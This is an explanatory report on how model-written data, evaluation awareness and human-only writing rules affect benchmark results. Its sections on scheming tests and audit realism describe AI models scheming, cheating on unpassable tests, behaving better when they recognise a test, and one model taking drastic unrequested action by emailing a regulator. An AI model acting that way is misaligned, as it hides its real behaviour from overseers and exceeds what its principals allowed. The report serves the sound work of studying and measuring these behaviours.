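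The researchers originally planned to require an average human rating of at least 4 out of 5 for naturalness, but no drafted scenario that met the other conditions scored that high, so they lowered the threshold to 3.

An unsuitable rubric can cause grading errors even when the answer key is correct. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses that already had correct human labels. It graded every response correctly when given only the question, the correct answer and the response. A second rubric added one line of metadata naming the hidden constraint, even for versions of the question in which the constraint no longer applied. With this rubric, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of the 96 correct responses to those versions as wrong.

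## Metadata, personas and background documents written by a model

The line of metadata that misled GPT-5.4 was supporting material, separate from the question and the answer. In some benchmarks, such material makes up most of the text. A difficulty label can determine whether an item stays in the test. A persona, an invented person with a job and habits, shapes what happens in a scenario. In tests of AI agents, which search files and take actions, the answer is hidden among invented emails and calendar entries.

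Background documents can change scores a great deal. For *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) had Claude models invent 160 organizations, with 570 hours of meetings and the emails and slides that go with them. They tested how well other models transcribe and summarize the meetings. In a sample of 50 meetings, an OpenAI system recovered 63.7 percent of the numbers and dates when it had only the audio and its own notes on earlier meetings, and 97.5 percent when it also had the emails, slides, agendas and staff lists. The invented documents contain no typos, so the records of a real office might help less.

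### Labels that decide which items stay

Suppose a model labels 500 engineering questions by difficulty, and the author keeps only those labeled hard. If the labels have almost no relation to real difficulty, as with GPT-4o mini in the BenchMaker experiments, the author has picked questions more or less at random and will wrongly describe the result as a hard test. If the labels instead reflect what is hard for the labeling model, keeping the hard questions puts that model at a disadvantage, while removing questions labeled too hard would give it an advantage.

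Some authors select scenarios by how models behave in them. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios for *SchemeArena* to test for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. Qwen3-32B, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 wrote the settings, roles, tasks and files. Four models then acted in each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if a judge, again Qwen3-32B, found that at least one of the four had schemed.

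Selecting scenarios this way makes sense for a stress test, which needs situations where scheming can happen, but it makes the four models used for selection look worse than others. Suppose each of the four schemes in a random 10 percent of scenarios, and does so every time it is tested on them. At least one of them would scheme in about 34 percent of scenarios (1 − 0.9⁴). Those scenarios would pass the filter, and each of the four models would scheme in 29 percent of them. A fifth model that schemes at the same rate but was not used for selection would still scheme in only 10 percent. Real models probably scheme in many of the same scenarios, which would shrink the gap. But the benchmark tests both o4-mini, which was used for selection, and o1, which was not, so the comparison may be unfair to o4-mini.

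### From a LinkedIn profile to a full inbox

Real inboxes are private, and labeling them is slow, so a test that needs thousands of workplace documents almost has to invent them. Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactivity*, did this for PROBE, a test of whether an AI assistant notices a problem at work that nobody has told it to look for. Each sample goes through five steps:

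1. Persona: a real LinkedIn profile supplies a job, an employer and a career summary. The 1,000 samples use 235 personas.
2. Workplace: a model invents colleagues, reporting lines, working habits and recurring difficulties. A senior account manager might have trouble keeping client documents up to date.
3. Problem: the model invents an urgent obstacle. In one example from the grading instructions, Timothy will miss a deadline because Martha has revoked his access to the company's financial data.
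4. Evidence: the model writes emails, calendar events and documents that reveal the problem, often with the clues spread over several of them.
5. Irrelevant documents: the model writes about 75 more, on subjects such as status updates, training and social events.

The tested model receives all of this, about 108,000 tokens on average, or roughly the length of a novel. It has to find the evidence, describe the problem and choose, from about 25 actions, the one that solves it.

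The details a model invents early constrain everything it writes later, so a tendency in step 2 can affect the whole sample. Checking personas one at a time would not reveal every such tendency, because a model could write 235 believable employees and still give nearly all of them similar problems with similar bosses. *MetaPersona* (2026), a system for generating synthetic survey respondents, therefore compares them with real people at three levels: whether each one answers like the person it is modeled on, whether the answers have the right spread across the group, and whether known relationships between traits hold.

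Like bad multiple-choice distractors, the irrelevant documents can be too easy to rule out. The instructions list the problems that these documents must not mention and suggest mostly routine subjects, so the evidence could stand out as the few documents in which something is going wrong. Pasternak and colleagues tried to prevent such shortcuts. One of their prompts adds urgency and specific details to irrelevant documents. They also had GPT-5 look for giveaways, and revised the data until GPT-5 could no longer solve any sample that way. However, they checked only five samples with one model, and GPT-5 was then evaluated on the benchmark, where it tied for first place with Claude Opus 4.1.

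The three human annotators saw only summaries of the evidence, about 1,000 tokens per sample, with the irrelevant documents removed, and no one searched the full set of documents. The annotators' average scores of 0.71 for identifying the problem and 0.67 for choosing the action show that the task is reasonably clear, but not whether searching the full set is a fair test.

### GPT-5 on data from three generators

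To find out whether the generator matters, Pasternak and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each produce 53 samples with 75 irrelevant documents, and gave them all to GPT-5. They measured its search with F1, which combines precision (the share of returned documents that are evidence) and recall (the share of the evidence that it returned):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

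If four documents contain evidence and the model returns five documents, of which three are correct, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. A model cannot get a high F1 by returning every document, because its precision would be very low.

| Model that wrote the data | GPT-5's search F1 | GPT-5's end-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.951 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.882 | 51.9% |
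| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.564 | 26.4% |

GPT-5 found the evidence far more reliably in data from OpenAI models. Pasternak and colleagues conclude that using a single generator can leave patterns specific to its model family, which related models exploit. They used a mix of three models for the full benchmark, mainly GPT-4.1.

The search results fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because GPT-5 is the only model with reported results. Claude's data may be harder for all models. Its irrelevant documents might be more convincing, or some might accidentally mention the problem, in which case GPT-5 would lose precision for reasonably selecting them. If Claude Sonnet 4 also scored much lower on its own data than on GPT-4.1's, there would be no reason to suspect family bias. *DevBench*, which tested several families on each generator's items, found no significant family advantage.

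The end-to-end results are even weaker. The difference between 30.2 and 26.4 percent is two marks out of 53 (16 against 14), which could easily be chance. The 25.5-point gap between the GPT-4.1 and Claude data is too large to dismiss as chance, since the margin of error is roughly 18 points. But GPT-5 also did 21.7 points worse on GPT-5-mini's data than on GPT-4.1's, and both generators belong to its own family, so much of the variation must come from something other than family.

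The same doubt affects another PROBE result. With 50 irrelevant documents, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 searched about equally well, but with 100, GPT-5's F1 was 0.377, compared with 0.293 for Opus and 0.256 for Sonnet. Pasternak and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 copes better with long inputs. If GPT-4.1 wrote most of those documents too, GPT-5 might instead be better at ignoring filler written by a model from its own family. Repeating the comparison with filler written by Claude would help settle this.

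### Scenarios that look like tests

Some benchmarks measure behavior, such as whether an agent cheats when it cannot complete a task. If the background emails or files look fake, the tested model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Recognising a test can bias a model's safety score in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a 2026 study of simulated security incidents, points out that a model may misbehave more if it thinks the setting is simulated, and less if it thinks its conduct is being tested. Most models in the study considered whether online services such as GitHub were simulated in a majority of runs, which does not mean they believed it.

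The second effect can make an unsafe model look safe. Suppose model A misbehaves in 2 percent of the scenarios it recognizes as tests and in 12 percent of the others. If it recognizes 80 percent of them, its measured rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 percent. Model B misbehaves 6 percent of the time whether it recognizes the test or not. B looks worse on the benchmark but would misbehave half as often as A in real use, assuming that A does not mistake real use for a test. (These numbers are made up.)

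Much of the evidence on recognition comes from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. In a Petri audit, one model invents the setting, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's actions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make these audits more realistic. Researchers often test such measures with the realism win rate. A judge model sees an audit and a real conversation side by side and decides which is more realistic, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit. A rate of 50 percent would mean that the judge cannot tell them apart.

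*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) applied this measure to 50 audits in which a coding agent is given a test it cannot pass without cheating. When the auditing model invented the system prompt, tools and code, the win rate was 4.6 percent. When it could use real ones, the win rate was 32.8 percent. The basic situation was the same in both cases, so most of the improvement probably came from the background material.

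Real files do not help as much when the situation itself is suspicious. In an audit where an agent learns that it will be shut down and replaced, the win rate stayed near zero even with real files. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0 percent, and adding real files to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3 percent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes environment-driven recognition, which comes from materials such as files, from task-driven recognition, which comes from the situation. Borrowing real documents can reduce environment-driven recognition, but task-driven recognition may be unavoidable in a test of extreme situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to judge real conversations less realistic when they contained harmful requests.

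Newer models are still good at spotting model-written audits. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) ran 149 audit scenarios on four models and had each model judge the realism of its own audits. It also tried a refined version, in which the auditing model wrote several candidates for each step and revised them using the tested model's criticism.

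| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary audits | Win rate, refined audits | Concerning behavior after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

Even the refined audits rarely passed for real with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Models recognize ordinary benchmarks too, so human writing does not solve the problem. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. On transcripts from SWE-bench, which is built from real software issues, GPT-5.4 usually answered "test" when asked where the conversation came from, but almost never when asked about the motive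 behind it. Measured recognition therefore depends partly on how researchers ask.

The model that wrote the assistant's side of a conversation also affects how test-like the conversation looks to a judge. Among real coding sessions in one experiment, all six judges rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. But the judges did not clearly favor their own model families. On a scale from 0 (real) to 1 (test), they gave sessions from their own family an average of 0.498 and other sessions 0.521.

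### Tidy agendas and clean code

Kissane and colleagues looked at the judge's reasoning to see how it recognised audits. The judge cited transcripts that were "too clean", unnatural user behaviour and seemingly artificial pressure on the agent. All three problems were less common when the audits used real files. Inconsistent tool results became slightly more common, probably because the auditing model had a more complicated setting to keep track of.

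People notice similar things in meetings invented by a model. For *OSynth*, 24 people who work in meeting transcription each saw pairs of excerpts, one real and one invented, and tried to identify the invented one. When they chose correctly, they often mentioned overly explicit agendas, almost no overlapping speech and unusually clean changes of topic.

The researchers had worked to remove such cues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the meeting transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.7 revised them up to five times while Gemini 3.1 Pro compared them with real transcripts and pointed out what looked fake. Raters correctly identified the synthetic excerpt 56.3 percent of the time, slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the excerpts had few obvious giveaways. For unrefined transcripts from a Claude Haiku model, the rate was 79.6 percent. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the revisions,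 because Haiku is also a different model.

The excerpts were only 150 to 300 words long, which might be too short to reveal a tidy story running through a whole meeting or a neat recap at the end. Porada and colleagues therefore also showed 100 complete transcripts, half of them synthetic, to GPT-5.4 one at a time. It identified only nine of the 50 synthetic meetings but never labelled a real one synthetic. This seems to reflect a strong tendency to answer "real" more than an inability to tell them apart.

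A similar tendency can make synthetic text look more convincing than it is. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a judge's accuracy on 30 real and 30 synthetic course reviews over three rounds of revisions to the prompt. The judge caught five synthetic reviews in the first round, one in the second and none in the third. Its overall accuracy in the third round was 43 percent, which implies that it labeled only four reviews synthetic, all of them real. The prompt may have improved, but this judge is a poor test of that because it labeled almost every review real.

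Showing texts in pairs removes this problem because the judge has to choose. But *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* found that the same transcript can win or lose depending on whether it comes first or second. The study's two Anthropic judges also correctly identified tests shown alone, but became less certain when a second transcript was present.

The choice of judge also matters. In early trials, *OSynth* used one Claude model to write, revise and judge the transcripts, and the model usually accepted the first version despite its unnaturally neat recaps and perfect turn-taking. An author who asks a model whether the scenarios it wrote look real may get a similarly lenient answer.

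### Whether recognition changes the score

Models can often recognize a test, but it is less clear how much this changes their behavior. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's safety-related behavior changed when researchers altered its internal signals for test awareness. These experiments provide better causal evidence than comparing different scenarios, because the scenario can stay the same.

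Attempts to measure the effect by making scenarios more realistic have given mixed results. Kissane and colleagues added real files and found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. But the judge still identified the audit in about two-thirds of the pairs, and a model might change its behavior only when it is nearly certain the situation is real.

In the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, concerning behavior rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5, but the refinement changed what happened in the scenarios as well as how real they looked. In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior was drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator about documented wrongdoing when it could not reach anyone inside the company. The refined audits no longer put it in that position. They also gave Sonnet 4.6 fewer blunt requests for harm, which it tended to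 refuse, and more harmful steps hidden in routine work, which it often carried out. These differences could change the scores even if neither model suspected it was being tested.

An author can avoid many of these problems by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They kept the opening of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. The model showed signs of test awareness about as often as in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. Background material still caused errors. The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would cheat in one particular way 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers blame such errors mainly on differences between the replay environment and the real one, including its tools. Ordinary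 conversations also rarely contain the dangerous situations that many safety tests cover.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents by starting each audit from a real work session. It compares the win rates of the original session and the continued version to see whether the invented part makes the session less realistic. A third of the real sessions used for comparison contain misbehavior, so a judge cannot identify the test by misbehavior alone.

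### What human realism ratings leave out

Many benchmark authors ask people whether the scenarios seem realistic. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) did this for a test of 904 scenarios, some written by people and some generated with Petri and a similar tool. Five people rated each of 100 of the scenarios, and "overall realism" averaged 4.10 out of 5. But this average includes ratings for clarity, relevance and whether the scenario tests the intended behavior. The two ratings closest to realism were lower, at 3.91 for naturalness and 3.86 for plausibility.

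Such ratings are useful for finding scenarios that make no sense. In *SchemeArena*, Qwen3-32B, which had helped write the benchmark, gave 200 scenarios an average realism score of 3.21 out of 4. People who rated 40 of the scenarios found the settings (3.83) and roles (3.88) plausible, but gave lower scores for whether the task could be solved (2.70) and whether the tools were appropriate (2.93).

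Neither study's ratings show whether a tested model would recognize the scenarios as tests. The raters judged whether a situation could happen, not whether a transcript was real or invented. A model may also notice patterns that people miss, or distrust a situation that people find believable, as Sonnet 4.5 did with real conversations. To find out what a model detects, researchers have to give that model both real and invented transcripts.

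## Human-only writing: what the rules say and whether they are followed

The simplest defense against generator bias is to have only people write the test. If no model helps write the answer key or choose the topics, neither can pick up a model's mistakes or habits. But the rule has to define what counts as help from a model, and the benchmark author needs a way to check whether the writers followed it.

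### From a near-total ban to disclosure

The strictest wording comes from machine translation. FLORES+ is a set of English sentences with translations into more than 200 languages. Researchers score a translation system by comparing its output with these reference translations. If a human translator had copied a reference translation from Google Translate, Google Translate would get nearly full marks for producing the same text again.

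WMT (2026), the main conference on machine translation, tells anyone adding a language that "using or even referencing machine translation output is generally forbidden". The ban includes post-editing (correcting a machine's draft), and the organizers must approve the rare exceptions in advance. The Open Language Data Initiative (OLDI), which collects the new translations, repeats the ban without the exceptions in its *Translation guidelines*, which every translator has to acknowledge. The word "referencing" makes the rule unusually broad, because it also covers a translator who reads a machine's version and then writes her own. She might keep the machine's sentence structure without copying a phrase.

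The ban covers only tests. Translators working on Seed, a companion dataset used to train translation systems, may correct a machine's draft as long as a person checks all of it.

Another track of the same conference has a much looser rule. WMT (2026) invites researchers to submit test suites, which are collections of texts that test for a particular weakness in translation. Researchers may use language models to create, extend and score these, provided the use is "clearly described in the paper" and "the results do not introduce biases". The second condition is much harder to verify than the first, which anyone can check by reading the paper, and the rules do not specify a test for it. To rule out the kind of bias Xu and colleagues found in translation, a test-suite author would have to run a similar comparison with texts from other writers.

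Some projects have stricter rules about sources than about how the questions are written. For *ELAIPBENCH*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) paid AI researchers to write 403 multiple-choice questions about AI papers. Their guidelines tell writers to "avoid selecting highly-cited or canonical academic papers", which a model may have memorized. None of the seven main guidelines covers whether writers may ask a chatbot for help. Models still influenced the test, because writers had to try each question on three models and revise it if any answered correctly. At first, 67 percent of the questions failed this check.

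None of these guidelines allows models only for suggesting topics or only for correcting language, though both would be natural compromises. Researchers seem fairly open to language correction. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked researchers when crowdworkers hired to write text may use a model. Of the 120 who answered, 22 mentioned editing or grammar, and only 14 said never.

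The two compromises carry different risks. When a model supplies only topics, the test may cover a narrow range of familiar subjects. When it only corrects language, the questions may take on its style, and Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which even light editing by a model changed a text's meaning. Either compromise is probably still much safer than having a model draft whole items, because people write the answer key.

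None of these rules mentions web searches either, although a search engine may now return an answer written by a model.

### Global PIQA and its 146 groups of authors

The Multilingual Representation Learning workshop (MRL, 2025) invited researchers to build commonsense tests in their own languages. It asked for human writing but did not ban language models. Each item has a prompt and two possible solutions. In one example, a light metal cup falls off a counter, and the solutions are that it will shatter or that it will bounce.

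The task page called for a "manually-annotated" dataset, while *Call for Contributions* (Chang, 2025) asked volunteers for a "manually-written" one. The requirements differ because a person can annotate a question that a model wrote. Each submission needed at least 100 original examples, a check by at least one native speaker, and a description of how the authors made the items. The page had no rule on language models, web searches or permitted sources. It said that "entirely manually constructed" datasets might need only a few paragraphs of description, so the organizers apparently expected some datasets that were not entirely manual.

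In June 2026, the workshop page for MRL (2026) still listed the next shared task as "to be announced" and gave no rules for it, so the page does not show whether the organizers have tightened the wording.

The 2025 task produced *Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark by more than 350 researchers. The organizers encouraged them to write by hand. Of the 146 groups, 128 reported drafting their examples entirely without models. Five used models only for topic ideas, and 16 used them for first drafts, which they then filtered, edited and checked. These counts add up to 149, so the categories must overlap slightly. Groups could choose their own sources, and 29 drew on material such as recipe blogs, question forums and how-to books.

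Starting from model drafts did not always save much work. Only two of the 16 groups reported what share of the drafts they kept, 14.6 percent in one case and 22.0 percent in the other. At those rates, a group has to read about 685 or 455 drafts to get 100 usable questions. A group working on Tamil found the models' questions "consistently inadequate", and one working on Azerbaijani discarded all of the questions its models wrote. Models may do better in languages with more training data.

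The organizers chose 100 examples for each of 136 language varieties from a full collection of 29,100. They took culturally specific examples first, such as those about local food or customs, and then general ones. Within each group, they gave priority to examples made without models. A culturally specific example drafted by a model could therefore be chosen over a general one written by hand. In the official set, roughly 560 of the 13,600 examples (4.1 percent) were made with help from a model.

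The organizers could give priority to human-written examples only because the groups had disclosed how they worked. The contributors had little reason to hide their use of models, because they were unpaid volunteers who received co-authorship and the organizers had not forbidden models. The 4.1 percent figure still depends on the contributors having reported their use honestly.

Models also had a small role in selecting the examples. The organizers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate the submissions into English and dropped examples that looked trivially easy or off-topic in translation. Some good examples may have been dropped because they translated badly.

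### How FLORES caught copied translations

People broke human-only rules before ChatGPT existed. In *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier version of FLORES+. They hired professional translators and clearly forbade them to use translation engines. They then ran five automatic checks on the first round of translations, for problems such as wrong language, odd length and poor fluency. The most significant problem they found was copying from public translation engines.

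Their check for copying uses spBLEU, which measures how much two texts overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. If two engines, A and B, both support the language, a sentence counts as a copy from A when

spBLEU(sentence, A's output) > 50, and

spBLEU(sentence, A's output) − spBLEU(sentence, B's output) > 20.

If only one engine supports the language, the first condition is enough.

The second condition protects honest translators. A simple sentence may have only one natural translation, so a good translator will end up close to both engines. A sentence that scores 85 against A and 55 against B is more suspicious, because it resembles one engine much more than the other, and the check flags it. But the same condition lets some copies through. If the engines produce nearly the same text, a word-for-word copy might score 100 against A and 85 against B, and the check would miss it. (These scores are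 made up.)

Goyal and colleagues sent back a set of translations if the check flagged more than 10 percent of its sentences. Each language had 3,001 sentences, so a translation could pass with up to 300 flagged. They chose the cutoffs of 50 and 20 by looking for clusters in the scores from tens of languages. This is a sensible way to choose a cutoff, but it doesn't measure how often the check flags an honest translator's work or misses a copy.

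This check would be harder to use against a modern chatbot, because a chatbot can word its answer differently each time and the translator can ask it to rephrase. A translation engine usually gives everyone the same output for the same sentence, so the organizers know what a copy would look like.

### Crowd workers in 2023

Many datasets depend on crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks through online platforms. Those paid per task can earn more by working faster, so they have a reason to use a chatbot.

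Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize the abstracts of medical papers. They trained a program to recognize ChatGPT's summaries and ran it on the 46 summaries they received. It classified 21 of them (46 percent) as model-written at a cutoff of 50 percent probability, and 15 (33 percent) at a cutoff of 98 percent. The sample is small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the lower estimate runs from 20 to 45 percent. The instructions did not mention language models, so these workers were not breaking a rule.

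*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a rule would reduce model use. This larger study gave the same kind of task to 720 workers on Prolific, a platform designed for research, and combined three forms of instruction with three levels of difficulty in copying the text. The table shows the estimated share of summaries written with a model.

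| Instruction | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request not to use models, combined with either obstacle, cut estimated model use by a little over 40 percent. The direct request alone had a much smaller effect. An indirect request, which asked workers to summarize "in your own words", had no statistically significant effect. This gives reason to doubt that vague phrases such as "manually-annotated" will stop people from using models, although researchers writing for co-authorship have different incentives from workers paid a few dollars.

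Some workers also hid their use of a model. The researchers concluded that 31 people had almost certainly used one, since they had finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of the 31 admitted it.

A ban that some writers ignore can still reduce bias considerably. Suppose a model would gain 6 points on a test it wrote entirely, which is about the average self-bias in mathematics in the *Silencer* experiments. If writers secretly used it for 16 percent of the items in an otherwise human-written test, it would gain about 1 point, assuming the advantage is proportional to its share of the items. At Global PIQA's 4.1 percent, the gain would be about a quarter of a point. The writers would probably use several models, which would divide the advantage further.

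### What researchers have seen since

These estimates are out of date, because models and their users have changed a great deal. More recent evidence comes mostly from what people report. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text responses from crowd workers, 44 had noticed responses written by models. This is the share of researchers who noticed any such responses, so it does not show how many workers use models. The survey paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34 percent of Prolific participants said they used models to answer open-ended questions.

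The true share of affected projects could be higher or lower than 44 percent. Researchers who had run into the problem may have been more likely to answer the survey, while others may have received model-written responses without noticing. Researchers with more than five years of experience reported seeing them more often (60 percent), perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. Few of the studies involved writing benchmark questions, so the rate for benchmark authors could be quite different.

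Most of the 44 had seen the problem coming. Before collecting data, 41 of them expected that workers might use models, and 31 of these took precautions:

- 68 percent warned workers about using models.
- 61 percent included attention checks.
- 32 percent disabled copying and pasting.
- 19 percent added CAPTCHA tests, which are meant to keep out automated programs.

All 31 researchers nevertheless found model-written responses in their data. The group could not include anyone whose precautions had worked perfectly, so this does not show that the precautions failed.

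Researchers handled the suspect text in different ways, and some used more than one. Fifty-seven percent excluded at least some of it, 27 percent kept it with a label, and 14 percent included it without special treatment. Anyone who later uses that unlabeled text will assume that people wrote it.

Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed about the use of language models said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. The instructions did not forbid this.

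### Keystrokes, pasting and text detectors

A keystroke log records what a writer types and pastes, including whether a long answer appeared all at once. In the Mechanical Turk study, workers pasted text in all 15 summaries flagged at the strict cutoff, but also in 26 of the 31 that were not flagged, because many pasted parts of the original abstract. Pasting alone is therefore poor evidence of model use. The researchers also measured each summary's overlap with the abstract. Of the 13 pasted summaries with less than 10 percent overlap, the detector classified ten as model-written, which suggests that the workers had pasted text from somewhere else.

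Blocking paste discourages some people from using a model because they have to retype its answer. It also removes one of the best clues to model use, since the log of someone who retypes an answer looks much like that of someone who wrote it. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that strict measures may make the remaining model use harder to detect and workers less willing to admit it. They also noted in 2023 that new tools could already read images and call a model without pasting. By 2026, according to the survey, a fully autonomous agent could complete an entire questionnaire.

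Text detectors vary widely in accuracy. The commercial detector GPTZero caught six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT. The detector they trained for this one task was 97 percent accurate on abstracts not used in its training. However, it was trained to recognize only ChatGPT's summaries, so it might do worse with other models. Among summaries written on Prolific, a similar detector flagged 55 percent of those whose writers had copied text and 9 percent of the others. The 9 percent could be false alarms or the work of people who retyped a model's answer.

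If few people break the rule, even an accurate detector will be wrong about many of the texts it flags. Suppose a model wrote 50 of 1,000 questions, and the detector flags 97 percent of model-written text and 3 percent of human writing. It will flag about 49 of the model's questions and 29 written by people, so more than a third of its flags will be wrong. A flag is therefore a better reason to talk to the writer than to withhold payment.

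People can also be good at detecting model-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), five people who often write with language models judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was almost always right. Only one of the automatic detectors, a commercial product called Pangram, did as well. The students in the operating systems course could not reliably tell ChatGPT's multiple-choice questions from their instructor's, but a quiz question gives a reader far less text to judge than an article does, and the students may also have had less experience with model-written text.

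None of these methods can detect a writer who takes only ideas from a model. If a writer asks a chatbot for a topic and three wrong answers, then writes the question in her own words, the text is human and the keystroke log looks ordinary. A ban on model-suggested topics therefore depends almost entirely on trust. Supervising writers in person is one alternative, and some of the surveyed researchers prefer a small in-house team whose work they can check regularly.

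Payment rules can also discourage writers from outsourcing the work to a chatbot. *ELAIPBENCH* pays a 60-yuan bonus when a colleague with access to the paper gets the question wrong, and it rejects questions that any of its three models can answer, so a writer who pasted in a chatbot's first attempt would probably earn little.

### What human writing costs

Human-only writing is expensive and slow. Dai and colleagues spent about 50,000 yuan on their 403 questions, or roughly 124 yuan ($17) each, which is thousands of times the cost of BenchMaker's model-written questions. Translating FLORES-101 into one language took 26 days on average, and retranslation brought the total to about two months. Of the 101 languages, 45 needed retranslation at least once.

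A ban can also lower the quality of the writing. In the Prolific study, summaries that the detector classified as model-written kept 40.1 percent of the essential keywords from the original abstract, compared with 31.2 percent for those it classified as human-written. Among the summaries classified as human-written, a direct request not to use models reduced keyword retention by a further 6.2 percent. The detector's mistakes may explain part of that drop. Without the request, more people probably used models, so the detector may have misclassified more model-written summaries as human-written, which would have raised the average. Disabling paste or showing the text as an image had no significant effect on keyword retention.

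Human writers also make many mistakes. In *ELAIPBENCH*, 38 percent of the questions failed the first evidence check, in which a second researcher had to reach the official answer using only the passages the writer cited. During its final review, *Global PIQA* changed 7.3 percent of the examples in the original language, although at least one native speaker had already written or checked each of them.

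The FLORES translations went through an even more elaborate process, in which a separate company rated each language from 0 to 100 and Goyal and colleagues accepted only those that scored at least 90. But *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) reports that in new human assessments of FLORES+ in Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani, many of the translations fell below that standard. The annotators also found many of the English source sentences too specialized and too focused on the English-speaking world, a problem that no rule about translation engines could have prevented.

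Rewarding people for difficult questions may introduce errors as well. *ELAIPBENCH* classifies 209 questions as hard because the colleague who tried them got them wrong. GPT-5 answered fewer than 1 percent of these correctly, which is worse than random guessing. Very effective distractors could explain this, but so could wrong answer keys, since a question with a wrong key also looks hard and earns its writer the highest bonus. The evidence check should have caught many such errors, but it would miss any where the second researcher misread the passage the same way the first did.

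## Web searches and AI assistants during writing

Google and other search engines now show model-written summaries above their ordinary results, so a benchmark writer can copy a model's answer without opening a chatbot. A search can also turn up a fact that any model with web access would find just as quickly, and that most models probably saw in training. A writer who pastes a draft question into an assistant to fix the grammar may be giving the question to a company that trains its models on users' chats.

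### The summary above the results

Suppose the engineering quiz bans language models, and a writer checks the answer key by searching Google for the designer of the Eddystone lighthouse that entered service in 1759. Google may respond with an AI Overview, a short answer with links to sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) says that a custom version of Google's Gemini model writes these answers. The writer can copy the name from the overview and honestly report that she did not use a chatbot.

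How often a writer sees an AI summary depends largely on how she phrases the search. Pew Research Center studied people's own Google searches. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries of several kinds. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States.

| Google searches | Date | Share with an AI summary |
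|---|---|---|
| People's own searches | March 2025 | 18% |
| People's own searches of ten or more words | March 2025 | 53% |
| Sample of real users' queries | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Short factual questions | December 2025 | 86.2% |
| The same questions reduced to keywords | December 2025 | 76.5% |
| Trending searches phrased as questions | March–April 2026 | 64.7% |
| Other trending searches | March–April 2026 | 9.5% |

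AI summaries seem to be appearing in more Google searches. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) cites two web analytics firms that put the share of all searches with a summary at about 43 and 48 percent in July 2026. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that Google produced a summary for 97.0 percent of 499 English test queries. People checking facts for a benchmark tend to ask specific questions, so they will probably see a summary in most of their searches.

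The summaries are mostly faithful to their sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split them into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. They found that 4.1 percent conflicted with the cited pages. Another 7.0 percent did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve, though many of these may be true.

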